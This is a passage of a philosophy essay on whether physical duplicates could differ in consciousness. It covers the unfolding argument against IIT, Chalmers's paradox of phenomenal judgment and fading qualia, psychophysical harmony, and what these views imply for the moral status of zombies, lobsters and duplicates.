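Researchers have argued much more about two related problems, both about systems that behave alike but differ inside. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) describe one for theories like IIT, which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other. Signals in a recurrent neural network can loop back to parts they have already passed through, while signals in a feedforward network travel only one way. Mathematicians have proved that networks of either kind can match any pattern of inputs and outputs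 as closely as desired. Every recurrent network therefore has an unfolded feedforward counterpart that behaves in the same way, though it may need many more units. According to IIT, only the recurrent network is conscious.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to nerve signals exactly as the original tissue did, so the patient still says she enjoys the sound of rain. If IIT's supporters accept that she hears it, their theory is wrong. If they deny it, they are relying on a difference that no report could confirm.

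The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists have to rely on physical measurements, based on what people report about their experience.
2. Every recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell such counterparts apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat internal workings as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out which internal workings matter.

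These theories would then be either false or outside science. Researchers could also build a network that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, smells ham. They would insert a recurrent part with the structure IIT associates with that smell, followed by a feedforward part that cancels the recurrent part's effect on behaviour.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence of IIT, which objects that the whole argument assumes a behaviourist and functionalist outlook. According to this defence, when we compare a person with a black box, we may take into account what we know about the person's insides. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT makes experience epiphenomenal, so its supporters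 cannot trust anyone's reports. They add that IIT's basic principles come from such reports, so anyone who accepts IIT has to reject its foundations.

That answer is too strong. A recording of someone saying "I'm in pain" feels nothing, but we can still trust people who say they are in pain. IIT's supporters can similarly trust the reports of ordinary brains and distrust those of unfolded ones. But Doerig and colleagues are right that no behavioural test could then show that the distrust is justified.

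Unlike the woman's physical duplicate, an unfolded brain differs physically from the original. The surgeon could see the implant on a scan, so a physicalist can accept that it changes what the patient hears. Doerig and colleagues think their argument favours functionalism. Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem implies that researchers could not tell which theory is true even if they examined every neuron.

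### A test that every theory fails

Kleiner and Hoel extend the unfolding argument to almost every theory of consciousness. Researchers test a theory by comparing the experience it predicts from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, with the experience they infer from the system's reports. A mismatch counts against the theory. Suppose a scan leads the theory to predict that a volunteer sees red, and she says "red", so the theory passes. Now suppose another system takes her place and also says "red", but its internal workings are so different that the theory predicts green. The researchers must again infer red, because the report is the same, so the theory fails.

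If internal workings can vary independently of reports, a replacement like this exists for every possible report. Either all the inferences researchers draw from reports are wrong, or the theory is false. Kleiner and Hoel think this affects most current theories, because a suitably programmed computer could in principle give the same reports as a brain.

A theorist could avoid the problem by making experience depend on the reports themselves. If people are conscious of exactly what they can report, predictions and reports will never disagree, so no experimental result could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel see only two ways forward. Researchers might find a theory on which internal workings and reports partly depend on each other, though Kleiner and Hoel know of no such theory. Or researchers might drop closure, so that theories of consciousness also predict how matter behaves.

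One objection is that researchers should trust only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel reply that the behaviour of an octopus in apparent pain would then tell us nothing about its experience. But researchers could give some weight to an octopus's behaviour, more to a human's reports, and very little to the reports of a machine built to imitate humans. A mismatch in the machine would then be only weak evidence against a theory that had succeeded with people. Kleiner and Hoel's other reply is harder to answer. Magnetic stimulation of a human brain might change the internal activity that a theory relies on without changing the person's reports.

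Kleiner and Hoel's argument doesn't apply to the two women, because it requires two systems with the same reports and different internal workings. The duplicate's internal workings are the same as the woman's, so any theory that predicts experience from physical data predicts the same experience for both. If the duplicate felt nothing, the theory would be wrong about her, but she would still say "Yes" when her friend asked whether it hurt, and the researchers would count the prediction as correct.

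## Could you know that you, or your duplicate, are not a zombie?

The duplicate would say "Yes, it hurts" whether or not she felt anything. If experience has no effect on matter, the same is true of you. If you could have a zombie twin, it would claim to be conscious as firmly as you do, and it would be wrong. This raises the question of what entitles you to make the claim.

### The twin who writes the same book

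Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin, who writes chapters about the mystery of consciousness. The twin praises deep greens and purples and argues with zombie physicalists, who are right about their world. Physical causes explain every word the twin types, and because Chalmers's brain goes through exactly the same steps, the same causes explain what Chalmers types.

He calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment ("phenomenal" means having to do with experience). It arises from four claims, all of which he thought in 1996 were probably true:

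1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts settle what people say and judge about consciousness. ("Judging" here means only being in a state that leads someone to say such things, so zombies can do it.)
3. Nobody could deduce from the physical facts that anyone is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

The first two claims imply that physics can explain everything we say about consciousness, and the third implies that this explanation never has to include experience. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth, because when we know something, the fact usually helps to explain why we believe it. For example, stars are part of the reason astronomers believe in stars. Chalmers can accept that experience doesn't help to explain why he reaches for a book, but he is much more disturbed that it doesn't help to explain why he says he has experiences.

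He thinks the paradox also affects physicalists who accept that zombies are conceivable, since they too can explain a person's words without using the concept of experience. But this seems less serious for them. If experience is physical, their explanation can mention it without using that concept, just as a chemist who explains rust by mentioning H₂O has mentioned water even if she has never heard the word "water".

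### The part of Chalmers that types

In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presses the objection against epiphenomenalists. He grants that a zombie seems easy to imagine if we think of consciousness as a passive listener who hears our thoughts. But you can notice yourself listening and say aloud, "I am aware that I am aware," and the listener then seems to have affected your lips. He compares consciousness to a black box left by aliens. You prod it, nothing happens, and you conclude that it has no effects, forgetting that you can see it. If the aliens had also left a box that really had no effects, you would never have known it was there.

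Yudkowsky then argues that Chalmers's theory undermines Chalmers's own reasoning. He uses "outer Chalmers" for the physical system that causes Chalmers's fingers to move, all of which exists in the zombie world too. There, the outer Chalmers concludes that it has experiences when it has none, so its reasoning must be faulty. It reasons in exactly the same way in our world. If the theory is true, a faulty reasoner wrote the book, and psychophysical laws that this reasoner cannot detect happen to make its conclusions correct. He adds that an AI that checked how each of its beliefs arose would treat a belief like this as a bug.

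Yudkowsky concludes that physicalism and Descartes's interactionism are both better theories than epiphenomenalism, because on either one consciousness helps explain why people talk about it. He is wrong to equate the belief that zombies are possible with epiphenomenalism, since interactionists can also hold that belief. But his argument is a very good objection to epiphenomenalism.

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell, who is sympathetic to epiphenomenalism, replied that a law of nature isn't a miracle. The psychophysical laws could have been different, but so could the constants of physics, and we still rely on them. He also denied that the outer Chalmers reasons badly. Without consciousness, he argued, it doesn't reason at all, and its words mean no more than birdsong. This second reply is hard to accept, because a zombie accountant could surely still get sums wrong.

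Tomasik has a simpler version of the objection. Physics explains why you say that there is "something more" to your mind than moving matter. If this extra thing has no influence on what you say, adding it to the theory explains nothing. He considers the reply that brains are generally good at finding the truth, even about galaxies too far away to see, so a clever brain's belief in dualism is some evidence for it. He answers that our intuitions are good guides to things our ancestors interacted with, and nobody has ever interacted with something that has no effects.

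A reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that physics explains only why a certain clump of atoms behaves as it does. Saying that this explains why *you* feel something assumes that you are the clump, which dualists deny. Tomasik replied that he meant physics explains what you say, write and do, and the brain activity that goes with it. He thinks moving atoms explain experience at least as well as any non-physical stuff would. Someone could likewise accept everything physicists say about lightning but insist that only Thor explains its true essence.

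The comparison with Thor is unfair because the woman with the stubbed toe is aware of her pain in a way that nobody is aware of Thor. Kokotajlo is right that explaining the word "ouch" doesn't automatically explain the feeling. But Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because if the person is more than the clump and the extra part has no effects, the clump produces everything the person says, including every argument for dualism.

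### Knowing a pain by having it

Chalmers replies that we don't know our experiences through their effects. If you see a table, your belief in it depends on a chain of causes that might have gone wrong, since you could be hallucinating and everything would seem the same. But everything could not seem the same to you if you had no experience, because how things seem is itself a matter of experience. He concludes that having an experience, which he calls being acquainted with it, justifies your belief that you are conscious, and that a causal link or a reliable process could not justify it.

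Acquaintance with an experience is different from belief about it, since people have many experiences that they form no beliefs about, and a distracted person may misjudge what she feels. But the woman's pain gives her evidence that her zombie twin lacks. Critics say that the twin would claim to have the same evidence, and Chalmers answers, "So what?" The twin's claim means that other people can't tell the two apart, but it doesn't follow that the woman can't know she is in pain.

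This is a good answer to the question of whether you might be a zombie, but a weaker answer to whether your belief is a response to your evidence. Suppose a juror has a folder on her lap that proves the defendant guilty, but she never opens it and votes "guilty" because she dislikes his moustache. She has the evidence and is right, but she doesn't know that he is guilty. If experience has no effects, the woman's judgment that she is in pain looks rather like the juror's vote, since she would have made it even without the pain. Chalmers accepts this but denies that it matters. He can point out that she is aware of her pain, whereas the juror is unaware of what is in the folder, but the woman's awareness still didn't lead her to the judgment.

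Chalmers explores a better option for the dualist, on which an experience can be part of a belief about it. When someone in pain believes "I feel *this*", the belief would contain the pain itself, as on Papineau's account of phenomenal concepts. A zombie could not have this belief, only a state that plays the same part in producing speech, so the belief could never exist without its evidence. This would also help with memory, because although yesterday's pain has no effects today, yesterday's belief about it was justified, and the brain state that went with that belief can cause a matching one now.

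That may be enough for private thoughts, but it doesn't help with what people say and write. Joseph Levine, quoted in Closer to Truth's *meta problem of consciousness*, says it is unclear how acquaintance could provide data for a theory of consciousness. Researchers have to state and defend a theory in words, and if epiphenomenalism is true, acquaintance with pain has never affected what anyone says or writes.

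### The interactionist's way out

Interactionists can reject the first claim in the paradox. They think the woman says "It hurts" because it hurts, so she knows about her pain in roughly the way astronomers know about stars. Her zombie twin makes the same sounds, but they have some other cause or none. This view requires physics to be incomplete inside the brain, which the physical evidence makes unlikely.

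In 1996 Chalmers thought that interactionism hardly helped explain how we know we aren't zombies. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that non-physical units called psychons act on the brain. We could describe how psychons affect neurons and each other without saying that they feel anything. We could then imagine psychons that have all the same effects but no experience, so we would still have to explain how we know we aren't zombies. This argument seems to prove too much. We can also imagine something other than stars causing astronomers' beliefs about stars, but if stars actually cause those beliefs, that is usually enough for knowledge. The argument does show that an interactionist who wants to be *certain* that she isn't a zombie will need acquaintance as well.

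### Why do we say these things at all?

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, turned the paradox into a research project. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience. The meta-problem is to explain why we *think* there is a hard problem, and why we say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical." Because speech is behaviour, he counts the meta-problem among the "easy problems", which scientists can solve by finding the mechanism that performs the relevant function.

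His earlier book sketches one possible mechanism. It describes a machine that can see its surroundings and reflect on what it sees. Asked how it knows there is a red tricycle over there, a sensibly designed machine will say that it just sees the tricycle, and that the tricycle just looks red. It won't list its active sensors, because it doesn't need access to that information. With enough curiosity, it might begin to wonder why red looks the way it does, and how electronic circuits could ever explain that. We could predict all this from the machine's design without deciding whether it is conscious.

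Suppose neuroscientists completed an explanation like this for human beings and found only ordinary physical causes. That would refute interactionism, at least about our reports of experience. It would also strengthen the case for illusionism, the view that consciousness is, or involves, an illusion produced by the way we look inward. Chalmers thinks the best argument for illusionism is one that tries to debunk our beliefs:

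1. We can correctly explain why people believe what they do about consciousness without bringing consciousness into the explanation.
2. If we can, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Atheists argue similarly that if psychology can explain why people believe in gods, the belief is poor evidence that gods exist. Chalmers replies that people posited gods largely to explain other things, such as the orderliness of nature, so a better explanation of those things removes the main reason for positing gods. Pain is itself one of the things that need explaining, rather than something people posited to explain other things.

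Physicalists who identify pain with a brain state can reject the first premise, because any explanation that mentions the brain state mentions pain. Epiphenomenalists have to reject the second, so they must rely on acquaintance to explain how we know we are conscious. Illusionists accept both. White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that every main position on the hard problem can explain our reports of consciousness in its own way, and that nobody can tell which explanation is correct without already taking a side. This seems right for positions that agree on the physics, but interactionists make different physical predictions, which evidence could count against.

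### Reasoning from one case

Suppose you are satisfied that you are conscious. If physics is causally closed, your duplicate will say that she is conscious whether or not she is. A dualist who accepts closure needs a reason other than her own report to believe that she is conscious.

The traditional argument that other people have minds, which John Stuart Mill gave in the nineteenth century, is an analogy. When I am injured, I feel pain and cry out. Other people have bodies like mine, and they too cry out when injured, so they probably also feel pain. This argument generalises from a single case, my own. It also assumes that pain causes the cry. Epiphenomenalists deny this, so they can't use the argument to infer pain from other people's cries.

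Chalmers appeals to laws instead. His experience varies with what his brain does in such detail that the match can hardly be an accident, so there must be a law behind it. Under the simplest suitable law, anything that processes information as his brain does has the same kind of experience. Rival laws add a further condition, such as that the creature must be Australian, or within a hundred million miles of a star, or David Chalmers. These laws also fit his evidence, but he rejects them because the extra conditions are arbitrary and unnecessary. We infer the laws of physics from limited observations in much the same way.

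The argument is stronger for an exact duplicate than for a robot. Many people believe that only living cells can produce experience, but an exact duplicate has living cells. Any condition for experience that she failed to meet would have to concern her location, her history or which particular woman she is, and physicists have found no basic law that singles out a place or a person. The argument is weaker for people who believe in souls, because if God gives out souls individually, they have to trust that he gives one to everyone.

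This reasoning relies on simplicity. Dualists can appeal to simplicity here and still resist the physicalist's appeal to it, because the rival laws all fit the evidence equally well. But a dualist who denies that simplicity is a guide to truth will struggle to explain why she believes other people are conscious.

### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives a further argument, about functional duplicates ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). He wants to show that under our laws of nature a silicon copy of your brain would be conscious. An exact physical duplicate shares your organisation too, so if he is right, she must be conscious as well. The argument starts by supposing the opposite:

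1. Suppose a robot has a chip for each of your neurons, connected in the same way, and feels nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn you into such a robot by replacing one neuron at a time. Each chip would respond to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so your behaviour would never change.
3. You are conscious at the start and, by supposition, not at the end. So your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
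4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would switch off a whole field of experience. No known basic law of nature has jumps like that.
5. If it faded, there would be someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe raves about the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels the mildest twinge.
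6. Joe would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet he would be wrong about nearly everything he feels. We know of no such case, so it is much more likely that experience doesn't fade and that the robot is conscious.

John Searle suggested that Joe might know he was going blind and want to shout it, while his mouth calmly said, "I see a red object." Chalmers replies that nothing in how Joe's brain works could account for this horrified thought, because his remaining neurons do what they always did and the chips do what the missing neurons did. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, and Joe's is not.

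A similar argument concerns what the robot experiences. If the robot saw blue where you see red, there would be two stages of the replacement that differed in at most a tenth of the brain but had noticeably different colour experiences. Surgeons could install the later stage's chips in the earlier brain as a backup circuit, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple in front of you alternate between looking red and looking blue, and you wouldn't notice.

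As Chalmers says, these are arguments about plausibility. Their weak point is the assumption that a clear-headed person's judgments match her experience. Chalmers has good evidence for this in his own case, if acquaintance works. But anyone who thinks the robot feels nothing already believes that a silicon brain can sincerely but wrongly claim to be in pain, and may not find it much stranger that a half-silicon brain is partly wrong. Epiphenomenalists, who think that experience never affects judgment, have particular trouble explaining why the two should match. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also points out that the conclusion is compatible with zombies in worlds with different laws.

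The idea of gradual replacement works better for physical duplicates. Suppose someone thinks the woman's duplicate feels nothing because she consists of different atoms. Then we could replace the woman's atoms, a few at a time, with others of exactly the same kind. Eating and breathing already do much of this, and nobody's pain fades as a result. (A soul might stay put throughout, so this won't persuade someone who thinks the duplicate lacks one.)

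### Why do burns hurt?

Even if the duplicate feels something, she might feel delight when she stubs her toe. In a more specific form of his argument from evolution, William James pointed out that harmful things tend to hurt and beneficial things tend to feel good. If feelings had no effects, he argued, natural selection could not have favoured this arrangement over the reverse, and it would be a mystery why burns aren't delightful and breathing isn't agony.

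In 1982 Frank Jackson, then an epiphenomenalist, answered evolutionary objections like this one with the example of a polar bear's coat. A heavy coat is a nuisance to the bear, but bears evolved heavy coats because warm coats are heavy. Feelings might likewise be a useless by-product of useful brain processes. This explains how feelings without effects could exist, but not why they fit our behavior so well. Thick fur can hardly fail to be heavy, but if dualism is true, the brain state that makes people pull away from a fire could have come with pleasure instead of pain.

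Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, develops this puzzle in detail. Pain seems by its nature to give us a reason to want it to stop, and our bodies behave in ways that fit that reason. Under different psychophysical laws, oranges might taste of rotten flesh while we ate them eagerly and praised the flavour. Or every brain state might come with the same lukewarm feeling all over the body, while we went on discussing paintings. Pautz calls the actual match between experience and behaviour "normative harmony". He argues that it is a problem for anyone who holds that experiences are distinct from physical states, that they give us reasons by their nature, and that physics is causally closed.

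Some physicalists accept all three, saying that brain states necessitate experiences distinct from them. Pautz replies that calling the links necessary doesn't explain why they are so convenient. Physicalists who say that pain is a brain state have no match to explain, because they don't treat the two as distinct. But Pautz thinks they must say that pain is bad because of how we respond to it rather than how it feels, which many people will find hard to believe.

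Interactionists can say that we pull away from a flame because pain is bad. Evolution can then explain why burns hurt, since animals that enjoyed being burned would die sooner. This is an advantage, but interactionists must still accept as a basic fact that pain drives us away from things rather than towards them.

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett treat the match between feelings and behaviour as evidence for God. A good creator would have a reason to choose laws that make feelings fit behaviour, whereas laws without a designer could have paired them in countless senseless ways. The argument has some force against epiphenomenalists who have no other explanation. But the match is also evidence for any other view that predicts it, including the view that pain is a brain state. The evidence is also odd, because philosophers would still publish papers on how well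 feelings fit behaviour in a world where oranges tasted of rotten flesh and people couldn't help praising them.

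## Would it matter if physical duplicates differed in mind?

If some people praised oranges that tasted to them like rotten flesh, their lives would be much worse than they claimed. Nobody could tell from the outside, but most of us would still pity them. Experience seems to matter for its own sake, as well as for what it leads people to do.

Whether it matters that experience is something further than the physical facts is a separate question. Water didn't become less useful when chemists discovered it was H₂O, and a physicalist can care as much as a dualist about whether the woman with the stubbed toe is in pain. Someone could also think that it matters enormously who is conscious but hardly matters what consciousness ultimately is.

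### Would you agree to become a zombie?

In *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), Charles Siewert asks readers to imagine choosing between staying as they are and losing all experience for good. If they lost it, the resulting zombie would keep working, seeing friends and making jokes, and their families would never notice. Siewert expects most people to refuse the change, and many to think it little better than dying.

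Some people might refuse because they picture the zombie's life as dark and lonely, which is a bad reason, since nothing would seem dark or lonely to a zombie. But dreamless sleep isn't unpleasant either, and few people would agree to sleep dreamlessly for ever while a double lived out their life. Physicalists can take the offer seriously too, even if they think no physical duplicate could be a zombie, by imagining surgeons replacing their brains with a device that behaves the same way but feels nothing.

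Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, asks about other people's lives rather than our own. He adapts the trolley problem, in which you must choose which of two tracks a runaway trolley takes, and it will kill whoever is on that track. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in decisions like this. Chalmers assumes that nobody else would gain or lose from the zombies' deaths.

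With a conscious human on one track and a zombie on the other, he strongly judges that we should save the human. He would still save the human if there were five zombies, though he is less sure. With a conscious chicken on one track and a whole planet of zombies on the other, he has no clear view. In practice he would kill the chicken, because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, a planet of eight billion zombies would count, on average, for as much as eight million chickens.

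Chalmers concludes that consciousness matters a great deal, but he is less sure that it is the only thing that matters. Some people think that a forest matters for its own sake even though it feels nothing, and if they are right, a zombie might matter too.

Chalmers thinks consciousness matters for more than the obvious reason, which is that conscious beings can suffer and enjoy themselves. He imagines "Vulcans", loosely based on the characters in *Star Trek*, who see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also considers humans whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it would be odd if losing the last trace of feeling made a huge difference. If they matter much less, then people with muted emotions matter less than passionate people, which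 he finds obviously false.

The philosopher Declan Smithies disagrees. He argues that without feelings we have no reasons that could justify our actions, and that a being with no feelings may have no moral status. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan who thinks science is important has a good reason to do an experiment. His own explanation, admittedly speculative, is that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. On this view, your zombie would keep your friends and finish your projects, but none of this would mean anything to it.

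If the duplicate had no experience, most of us would think she mattered far less than the woman. If she lacked only the pain in her toe, we would think she mattered just as much but didn't need the ice pack.

### Is experience really so special?

The philosopher François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that if materialism is true, experience probably doesn't have the special importance we give it. We worry a lot about whether a patient will feel pain during an operation, but if an anaesthetic prevents this, we hardly care that the patient's brain may still be in a state very similar to pain. Kammerer thinks we use consciousness as a "magic bullet" to settle who matters, although we disagree about what it is. He compares this to people agreeing that we must obey God's will while disagreeing about what God wants.

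Kammerer points out that pain doesn't seem to be just activity in nerves. If it is, introspection misleads us to some extent. But introspection is also why we are so sure that pain is bad, since we only have to attend to a pain to be convinced. He argues that if we can't trust introspection about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how bad pain is. Our belief that pain is bad would then be no safer than other moral beliefs that once seemed obvious, such as the belief of most ancient Greeks that slavery was acceptable.

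People who think thunder is the anger of the gods are wrong about what it is but right that it is loud. A physicalist could say that we are similarly right that pain is bad, even if we are wrong about its nature. Kammerer answers that once we know introspection misleads us, we need some reason to think it is reliable about pain's badness. That is a fair demand, but introspection may mislead us less than he assumes. It may only fail to reveal that pain is physical, rather than representing pain as non-physical. Leonard Dung has also defended the ordinary view against Kammerer's arguments, and Kammerer (2024) replied in *Sentientism still under threat*.

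Kammerer suggests we base ethics on something else, such as desires. On this approach, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. He thinks we can define a desire by what it does, without mentioning how it feels. But then zombies have desires too, since they shout for help and struggle to get off the track. If the strength and number of such desires were all that counted, we should save five zombies rather than one human. We should also care equally about the woman and her duplicate, even if only one of them could feel anything.

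Anyone who finds this incredible has some reason to think that experience matters in itself. But that reaction doesn't refute Kammerer, who argues that our confidence in such judgments may be misplaced.

### Which duplicate should you save?

Suppose the woman and her duplicate are trapped in identical burning houses. Their lives and surroundings have matched physically until now. Both are shouting for help, and you can reach only one.

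A physicalist thinks both women are terrified, because their brains are in the same state. A naturalistic dualist, who believes in basic laws linking brains to experience, thinks so too, because those laws apply in both houses. So the physicalist and the dualist would both toss a coin. If one house had two duplicates in it, they would both choose that house, provided they count two exactly similar lives as two.

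The dualist may also believe we should let five zombies die to save one conscious human. But this belief makes no difference here, because he doesn't think there are any zombies in the houses.

Only someone who thinks that physically identical regions of our world can differ in mind has any reason to choose differently. She might believe, for example, that God gives souls to some bodies and not to others. This is an unusual view even among dualists. According to Balog, no property dualist who accepts causal closure has advocated doing without laws linking the brain to experience, probably because without them it would be hard to explain why our experience and behaviour go together.

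Suppose this rescuer thinks exactly one of the women is conscious. She has an excellent reason to save that woman but can't find out which one it is, because their words and brain scans would match. So, like the physicalist, she has to toss a coin. If she thinks instead that each body has a 90 per cent chance of being conscious, she will also do what the physicalist does and go to the house with two women, where she can expect to save 1.8 conscious people rather than 0.9.

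Her religion might tell her which of the women has a soul, but nothing in the houses could confirm it. If the woman herself is directly aware of her own fear, she is in a better position, because she knows that saving herself would save a conscious person.

### Is there always an answer about lobsters?

Nobody has to choose between exact duplicates, but people do have to decide how to treat lobsters, insects and perhaps machines. Their insides are very different from ours, so the nature of consciousness may affect how we should treat them.

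Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, considers what follows if consciousness is some complicated physical or functional property of the brain. Suppose that in humans it is synchronised firing of nerve cells, which brings together information from different parts of the mind, and that some aliens have no nerve cells and combine information in another way. Our word "conscious" might not apply to them, but Lee argues that what they have could be just as significant as consciousness, and that there would be no deep divide between them and us.

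Lee also imagines people who use the word "conscious" almost as we do, except that our word narrowly includes lobsters and theirs narrowly excludes them. Both groups think it is wrong to boil alive animals that consciously feel pain, so they may disagree about what to do with a lobster. On the view Lee develops, the other group may not be missing anything, contrary to common sense, because the property they pick out could be as important as ours. It would then be true that lobsters are conscious, but we would learn nothing significant about lobsters by finding this out.

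This conclusion depends on reductive physicalism, the view that we can in principle say what consciousness is in entirely non-mental terms. Lee accepts that if property dualism is true, consciousness is a basic ingredient of the world and is obviously significant. He is mainly concerned with whether consciousness marks a deep division in nature, rather than with ethics. But he points out that we normally think real pain is worse than a zombie's imitation of it because the two are so different in nature.

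According to Kammerer, David Papineau went further in 2002, arguing that our concepts of experience are vague, so whether some creatures are conscious may have no answer. Kammerer's own version is that "consciousness" refers to whatever real process best fits our judgments about our own experience. Lobsters have something that resembles this process in some ways but not in others, and they presumably make no such judgments about themselves. So nothing determines whether the resemblance is close enough, and we have to decide how to use the word. Kammerer thinks this partly arbitrary decision is a poor basis for deciding whom we may hurt.

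The woman and her duplicate don't raise this problem, because any physical process the word refers to in one of them also occurs in the other.

Derek Parfit found it incredible that a question about pain could be empty. In a passage Lee quotes, he discusses an injured insect that wriggles vigorously. Parfit thought that even if we knew everything about its behaviour and nerves, there would still be two quite different possibilities, that it is unconscious or that it is in great pain. Many physicalists would probably agree. The intuition is very strong for agony but weaker for the faintest experiences, such as those of someone just coming round from an anaesthetic, so it may be easier to accept that some questions about the edges of consciousness have no answer than to accept this about great pain.

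It isn't obvious how much this would change what we do. Suppose a dualist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that lobsters feel pain. She would see boiling a hundred of them as a gamble that causes either a hundred pains or none. A physicalist who follows Papineau might think there is no gamble, and decide that whatever happens in a lobster counts for a fifth as much as a definite pain. Both could go to the same trouble to avoid boiling the lobsters. But there would still be a fact for the dualist to discover, even if no experiment could reveal it, whereas a physicalist who knew all about the lobster's nerves would only have to decide how much to care.

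### The red inside the black rock

Lee thinks reductive physicalists should probably accept that nearby physical properties might be just as significant as consciousness. In *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, Pautz (2017) treats this idea as a reason to reject their view. If we are conscious of a colour, we are aware of it and have reasons to believe things about it in a way that nothing else seems to match. In *The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance*, Pautz adds that this is part of why we value consciousness.

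Pautz asks what it could be, in physical terms, for someone to be conscious of black. He thinks the most promising answer is that she has a brain state that black things normally cause and that she can use in forming beliefs. To test this answer, he imagines a planet where every object has a black shell with a red core, a grey shell with a reddish-orange core, or a white shell with a green core. A fast chemical process links the two colours, so changing either would change the other.

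A woman called Mary lives there and looks at a black rock. She has never seen inside one. Her brain state depends on the red core as well as the black shell, because the two colours are different steps in the same causal chain. Pautz calls her relation to the black "tracking-17" and her relation to the red "tracking-18". Since Mary sees only black, the physicalist has to say that being conscious of a colour is tracking-17. But tracking-18 is almost exactly the same relation, with one more causal step. Mary's awareness of black would then be almost exactly like her relation to red, which she isn't aware of at all.

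Pautz also asks what Mary has reason to believe. When she sees a black rock, a grey one and a white one, she can tell that black is more like grey than like white. At the same time, she is tracking-18 red, reddish-orange and green. If this entitles her to conclude that red is more like reddish-orange than like green, she has evidence about colours she has never seen. If it doesn't, a tiny physical difference separates a relation that gives her reasons from one that gives her none. Pautz compares this to saying that we have a duty to relieve one degree of pain but no reason to relieve the next.

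This is a good argument against the view that consciousness is a kind of tracking. It is less effective against physicalists who think that we are aware only of features of our own brains. Pautz answers that experience presents us with round and coloured things in space, and brain states aren't like that. A reductive physicalist could also accept that consciousness is less special than it seems, but she would then have to say that Mary's relation to the red she has never seen is about as significant as her relation to the black in front of her. That is very hard to believe.

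Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that physical duplicates could differ in mind. Pautz says his view is compatible with a form of materialism in which physical facts give rise to consciousness, although consciousness can't be defined in physical terms. Someone who holds this view can agree with Parfit about the insect and with any physicalist about the two women. So the question about lobsters depends on whether consciousness can be reduced to something else, not on whether zombies are possible.

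### Not gold but gilt

That helps Burgess, who thinks that the mental doesn't supervene on the physical but that philosophers have greatly overrated the issue. He says that if people accepted both his conclusions, the dualists would win the trophy and then learn that it was "not gold but gilt". Like Lewis's Victorians, he cares more about whether minds can change the course of events, a question on which epiphenomenalists and physicalists agree. Burgess recalls that Friedrich Engels, an avowed materialist, described T. H. Huxley's epiphenomenalism as "shamefaced materialism".

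The burning houses case supports Burgess, since someone who accepts supervenience and someone who rejects it would make the same rescue. A defender of the traditional debate could reply that it matters what sort of thing we are, even if the answer doesn't affect what we do. People care about whether the universe had a beginning, although few of their plans depend on it. This reply gives us a good reason to find the question interesting, but no reason to think that anyone's welfare depends on it.

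Balog goes further and suggests that physicalism and dualism may both be true. She means the kind of dualism that accepts causal closure and still says that experience has effects. Its supporters expect the same links between brains and experiences as physicalists do, and disagree only over whether those links are necessary or are laws that could have been different. Balog argues that the two sides use different concepts of property and necessity. For a physicalist, a property is whatever plays a part in causes and effects, so "this throbbing" and "that nerve activity" can pick out one property even though nobody could work this out by reasoning. For a dualist, concepts as independent as these must pick out two properties. Balog thinks each side describes the same reality correctly in its own vocabulary.

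Ordinary disputes about words are easier to clear up. If yesterday was 10°C and today is 20°C, today looks twice as hot in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the figures are 50 and 68. Everyone can agree about the weather and see that the disagreement comes from the scale. Balog thinks physicalists and dualists lack a more basic vocabulary in which they could agree, which is why their dispute seems so mysterious. She also admits that we can't turn one theory into the other by swapping words, as we could if a physicist had exchanged "electron" and "molecule".

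Realists reply that at most one of the theories can match reality, even if nobody will ever know which. Two interpretations of quantum mechanics might make all the same predictions, but most philosophers would still say they describe different worlds. Balog answers that nothing we know rules her proposal out. This is a modest defence, since nothing we know rules out the realists' position either.

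Balog's proposal is most plausible for the two women, because physicalists and dualists agree about everything either woman feels. It is less plausible for lobsters if Papineau is right. A physicalist who follows him thinks there may be no fact about whether a lobster is in pain, while a dualist may insist that there is one. Balog says her view doesn't make reality indeterminate, so the physicalist and the dualist can't just be describing the same lobster in different words. To accept her proposal, a physicalist would probably have to agree with Parfit that the lobster is either in pain or not.
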